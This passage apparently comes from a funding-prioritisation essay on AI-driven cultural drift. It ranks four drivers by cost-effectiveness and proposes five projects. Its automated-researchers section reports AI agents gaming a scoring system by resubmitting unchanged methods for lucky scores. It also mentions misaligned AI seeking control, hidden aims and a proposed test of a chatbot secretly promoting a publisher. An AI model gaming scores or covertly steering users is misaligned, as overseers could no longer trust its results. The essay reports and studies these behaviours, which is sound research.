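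None of these gaps reaches the factor of 100 at which 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident in a ranking. By a rough calculation, if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the inputs vary independently, machine preference ranks above convergent bias about 85% of the time, and goal-directed influence ranks above commercial pressure only about 60% of the time. So the top of the ranking deserves some trust, but the bottom two are close to a tie.

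### The smallest field and its weak points

The 10% share for machine preference is the input most likely to be wrong, because most of the evidence for a large preference comes from shop listings and résumés. *The human-authorship halo* tested literary writing and found that AI models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time when they didn't know who had written a text. For product descriptions, models chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time.

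A gap could still exist at 49% if readers chose the AI text much less often. A strong habit of picking the first option would also pull the figure toward 50%, as Žatuchin found in the product, paper and film data. Still, the result makes it quite possible that models choosing between novels have little or no bias to correct. Xion and Nejdl, however, cite work that found the same kind of preference in searches for images and videos, which would make the share larger.

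The formula also favours the smallest field, even though that field may be the one that least deserves a high ranking. Four people spread over several universities can't build shared tests, check one another's results and persuade companies all at once. One way to allow for this is to treat every field as if it had at least 20 people, though this is itself an assumption. The table shows how this and other changes affect the estimate for machine preference.

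| Assumption | Machine preference | Convergent bias | Goal-directed influence | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,600 | 240 | 50 | 38 |
| No field counts as smaller than 20 people | 350 | 240 | 50 | 38 |
| Machine preference causes 1% of drift instead of 10% | 160 | 240 | 50 | 38 |
| Both changes | 35 | 240 | 50 | 38 |
| AI agents add the work of 40 people on fixes | 160 | 240 | 50 | 38 |

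With a minimum of 20, machine preference still comes first, but its lead over convergent bias shrinks to about 1.5 times, and the chance that it is really ahead falls to about 70%. With a minimum of 30, the two tie. If machine preference also turns out to matter little for culture, it drops from first place to last. A funder would therefore learn more from a study of how selectors treat stories, songs and pitches than from more precise headcounts.

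A funder can partly avoid the threshold by paying for a team. Adding six people to a field of four removes about 0.66% of all drift, or 1,100 ppm per person, if ten people are enough to finish the work.

### How large goal-directed influence would have to be

The base estimate makes goal-directed influence twice as large a cause of drift as machine preference. Their ranking would reverse only if that ratio were about 64. If the two were equally tractable, the ratio needed would be 26, and with a minimum field size of 20 it would be 14. Since the four shares add up to 100%, a ratio of 64 is possible only if machine preference causes less than about 1.5% of the drift. A ratio of 14 is easier to believe, and would hold if, for example, machine preference caused 5% and goal-directed influence 70%.

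Some people care about goal-directed influence because a misaligned AI system could take control of much more than culture. They may well think it hundreds of times as important, but then they have to count everyone who works on that larger danger. With 1,200 people in the field instead of 115, the break-even ratio rises to about 670, or 150 with the minimum field size. Someone who values preventing a takeover highly enough can still reach those ratios, but their reason for working on goal-directed influence would then have little to do with cultural drift.

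The number of people working on goal-directed influence is also rising quickly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025) estimates that AI safety grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that the people focused on making AI safe might still fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be only a few hundred, probably because the two writers count different people. If the number of people who look for hidden aims also grows by 40% a year, it will rise from 115 to more than 300 within three years, and each newcomer will add less than half as much as today.

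### Research or advocacy

The effect of any remedy on its driver is roughly its strength multiplied by its use:

share of driver removed = share removed where someone uses the remedy × share of cases in which someone uses it

Suppose a fix halves machine preference in any selector that uses it, but no selector uses it yet. Raising its effectiveness from 50% to 60% would achieve nothing for now, while getting a tenth of selectors to use it would remove 5% of machine preference overall. If half of all selectors already used it, the two improvements would be worth the same. In general, ten more percentage points help most when added to whichever is smaller, effectiveness or adoption.

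Applied to the remedies for each driver, the rule divides the work like this:

| Remedy | Strength in tests | Use now | Where the next person adds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained search models | Removes about half the bias | No known live system | Advocacy with search companies |
| Selectors that judge stories or pitches fairly | Untested on culture | None known | Research |
| Chatbots that offer several varied answers | More variety within one model | Available on request, rarely the default | One trial, then advocacy |
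| Different training at rival companies | Untested | None known | Research |
| Feeds that rank by stated preference | Changes what people see; effect on taste unknown | The EU is pressing TikTok | Advocacy on what the EU measures |
| Audits for hidden aims | Work best with internal access | Mostly developers auditing themselves | Advocacy for outside access |

An advocate for a fix has to show a company that the problem exists in its own product and that the fix won't damage that product. Both require practical research, such as running the company's own search engine on matched pairs of texts. Another paper showing the bias in an academic model would persuade hardly anyone who isn't already convinced.

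For gradual disempowerment as a whole, 80,000 Hours recommends research now and expects policy work to matter more once people understand the threats and solutions better. That order suits the rows marked "research" better than it suits the EU's case against TikTok and its review of the audiovisual directive, since both may end before the research does. An advocate can ask for a requirement to measure variety without knowing the right remedy, and the requirement would later help the researchers.

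### Measuring drift as a whole

Effort could instead go to measuring human influence over culture as a whole, leaving the separate drivers to others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content people make, how common and deep human-AI relationships are, and how culture passes between people as AI spreads. They also want tests of whether AI models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent new ideologies. One open question they list is how to tell whether any intervention works.

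Sahoo turns this idea into a number. Besides the production index, his index of human influence has three parts:

- selection, the share of decisions about what to show in which a person has real power to overrule the algorithm, with each channel weighted by its reach
- participation, the share of people's social time that they spend with other people rather than with AI
- diversity, the variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1

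The index is a weighted average of the four parts, and citizens' assemblies would set the weights. Companies whose AI systems have a large cultural reach would report their contribution every quarter. An average can hide a loss, because with equal weights a rise in participation from 0.7 to 0.9 cancels a fall in diversity from 0.8 to 0.6. Sahoo avoids much of this problem by having a sharp fall in any one part trigger a review.

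The diversity part has a subtler weakness because it can rise while culture as a whole becomes less varied. Suppose AI-made work has a variety of 1.5 on his scale and human work 2.0, which gives a score of 0.75. If human authors then copy chatbots and their own variety falls to 1.6, the score rises to 0.94. Sahoo notices that the human baseline could shrink and says the assemblies would have to reset the minimum. Recording a baseline now and never updating it would be a simpler safeguard.

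The index is untested, and even a perfect version would be more useful as a warning, because funders couldn't use it to choose a remedy. The production index might fall because AI-made books are cheap, because shortlisting tools overrate them, or because readers like them.

The same arithmetic applies to measurement work. About 320 people work on the four drivers combined. If better measurement made all of them 1% more effective, it would remove about 270 ppm of drift, slightly more than adding one person to convergent bias would. A one-person measurement project would be worth funding ahead of convergent bias if it saved the others about three person-years of misdirected work each year. To match one more person on machine preference, it would have to make everyone 6% more effective, or 1.3% if every field is counted as having at least 20 people. Shared data used by several fields could plausibly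 produce a 1% gain, but a national index would contribute nothing if nobody consulted it before making decisions.

### When one remedy strengthens another driver

Side effects could reverse the ranking, because a small increase in a large driver of drift can outweigh a big cut in a small one. On the base estimate, halving machine preference would remove 5% of all drift. If the same remedy also increased commercial pressure by 11%, that increase would cancel the gain.

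Some of the remedies carry this risk. Rewriting listings in one style adds to convergent bias, more varied chatbots help firms that test content in bulk, and feeds ranked by a language model may introduce machine preference.

Authorship labels could help or harm. In *The human-authorship halo*, models chose 64.1% of AI texts when false labels credited them to human authors, up from 49.4%. The pattern held when the AI label read "written by an award-winning AI" and when both labels were neutral. Honest labels might therefore make AI selectors choose human work more often. But labels would also let publishers raise the selection rate of AI texts by about 15 percentage points by falsely claiming human authorship, so a labelling rule without checks could reward dishonest publishers.

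Other combinations work in a funder's favour. Keeping human writing in training data protects rare ideas, and it may also remove one cause of search models' preference for AI text. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers shifted strongly toward AI text after training on AI-written passages. It wouldn't remove the preference altogether, because training on the human-written passages in MS MARCO often shifted them the same way.

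Anyone testing a remedy should measure the other drivers at the same time. Researchers who train models to be safer already do something similar by rejecting any method that fixes one fault but significantly worsens another.

### Moving the burden onto the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to restrain another can make the first part more powerful and leave everyone more dependent on it. No trial of a single remedy would reveal this side effect. If states protect people from AI-driven cultural change by deciding which expression is acceptable, they gain great power over how citizens understand the world. If voters instead get more control over the state, a drifting culture would steer the state more directly.

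This counts most against subsidies that officials award on their own judgement, and least against lotteries, published measurements and audits that compare selectors with human readers, because none of these requires officials to judge taste.

Most of the remedies that depend on the state, such as quotas and levies, address commercial pressure, which already ranks last among the drivers. Discounting them further would leave that order unchanged, but among the remedies for commercial pressure it would favour artist lotteries and changes to recommenders over quotas.

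### Automated researchers

AI agents may soon do much of the research that the formula treats as scarce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in smaller language models, including flattery, deception and social bias. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the others' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. After a monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

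The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. It combined three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero. The best methods also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had also proposed methods, and the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

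The contest was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test it. Each winning score was the best of about 150 attempts, and luck will have helped some of those. Still, Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, far below the $150 an hour they paid researchers. At those rates, five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960 before computing time, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

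Machine preference suits this method well because anyone can measure it as a single number on pairs of short texts, and researchers already know several partial fixes. If agents added as much work on fixes as 40 people, the next person would remove 160 ppm instead of 1,600 ppm, and convergent bias would rank first.

Agents need tests to improve against, though, and Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on only one test didn't produce a fix that generalised. Before agents could start, somebody would have to collect human judgements of several kinds of cultural work and keep one set hidden. A person would add most by doing this. Agents also can't make a search company install a fix. They would make the fix stronger while its use stayed at zero, so automating research makes advocacy relatively more valuable.

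Agents working on the same fault mostly settled on the same kind of method. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, and for power-seeking, 95% relied on one family of techniques. If several companies used the same agents to train their chatbots, those chatbots might become more alike, which would strengthen convergent bias, though nobody has tested this.

Agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Selector tests would tempt them to do the same, because repeated runs can differ a lot, as they did for the film summaries Žatuchin examined.

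Automation has less effect on the estimates for the other two drivers. Agents can train a model not to flatter, but a company that wants its chatbot to favour certain products would have no reason to run those agents. Commercial pressure comes from what platforms earn, which training research doesn't change.

### If drift solves itself, or limits don't last

80,000 Hours lists several objections to working on gradual disempowerment, including that it may be solved by default, because advanced AI will help people deal with it if they avoid the other dangers first. If that were equally likely for all four drivers, every estimate would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would not change. The lower estimates would still matter to a funder comparing cultural drift with malaria.

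The ranking changes only if some drivers are more likely than others to solve themselves, and the measurable ones probably are. If convergent bias had no chance of solving itself, machine preference would need an 85% chance of doing so for the two to rank equally, or about a one in three chance with a minimum field size of 20. One in three seems a reasonable guess given what agents can already do with measurable faults, so a funder who accepts that minimum should treat the top two drivers as equal.

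The opposite worry is that remedies work only temporarily. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules limiting AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Countries that adopt such rules may also lose ground to those that don't.

On this argument, a remedy should last longer the less the people who apply it have to give up. A search company that corrects its ranking gives up a little accuracy at most, and may please its users. A platform that stops ranking by viewing time loses revenue every day and will keep looking for ways to return to the practice. The risk that a remedy is only a stopgap therefore weakens the case for work on commercial pressure most and the case for work on machine preference least.

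The calculation can also include how long a remedy lasts. On the base estimate, work on machine preference with an effect lasting three years would be as valuable as work on convergent bias with an effect lasting twenty. With the minimum field size, the effect of the machine preference work would have to last about fourteen years to match. Even a short-lived remedy can allow time to record a baseline of human judgements.

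### Five first projects

Together, the five projects below would cost about $315,000 to $1.07 million, based on the earlier range of $150,000 to $500,000 for a year of one person's work.

| Project | Owner | Cost | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test ten current AI models as selectors of book pitches | A university group that studies search, with an association of literary agents | $20,000–65,000 | Fewer than three models prefer AI text by clearly more than 5 points over human judges |
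| 2. Build tests of machine preference for five kinds of cultural work, then let AI agents search for fixes | A machine-learning group, with a search or shopping service as partner | $60,000–275,000 | The best fix closes less than half the gap on hidden data, or no service agrees to a trial within six months |
| 3. Compare a chatbot that offers varied ideas by default with an ordinary one and with no AI | The maker of a writing tool, with a university supervising the writers | $40,000–130,000 | The varied chatbot recovers less than half the lost variety, or most writers switch the setting off |
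| 4. Record 10,000 blind judgements of human and AI work as a permanent baseline | A national library or sound archive | $180,000–535,000 | A repeat of 1,000 judgements after two years moves by less than 5 points, and no other team has used the data |
| 5. Ask the EU to make TikTok measure the variety of its feed and the share that AI made | A digital-rights group with a lawyer | $15,000–60,000 | The final decision or TikTok's commitments include neither measure |

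The first project should come early because it could move machine preference from the top of the ranking to the bottom. It can reuse the audit designed for a literary agency, with one set of human judgements for all ten models. "Clearly" means that the whole 90% interval for the gap lies above 5 points, both for all pairs and for the pairs whose result doesn't depend on order. If the project stops there, the money set aside for the second project should go to convergent bias, starting with the third project.

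The second project begins only if the first finds a real preference. Its agents should also have to keep ranking quality within 2 points out of 100 and leave the variety of the results unchanged. Most of the budget pays one person for three to six months to choose the texts and organise the judging. The agents should cost a few thousand dollars at most.

If the third project succeeds, advocacy should come next, because the project's result would give campaigners something specific to ask of chatbot makers. The fourth and fifth projects shouldn't wait for the others, because more of the possible judges get used to AI prose every month and the EU could close its case at any time. The 5-point limit in the fourth project is roughly the largest change chance alone would produce between two samples of 1,000 judgements.

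None of the five addresses goal-directed influence, which far more people work on than machine preference and which is attracting more people quickly. The only project in that area worth adding is the experiment with a chatbot that secretly promotes one publisher. It would cost about £20,000, so an AI company or a government safety institute could add it to its existing manipulation tests, and could stop after one round if the publisher's share of choices rose by less than 6 points.
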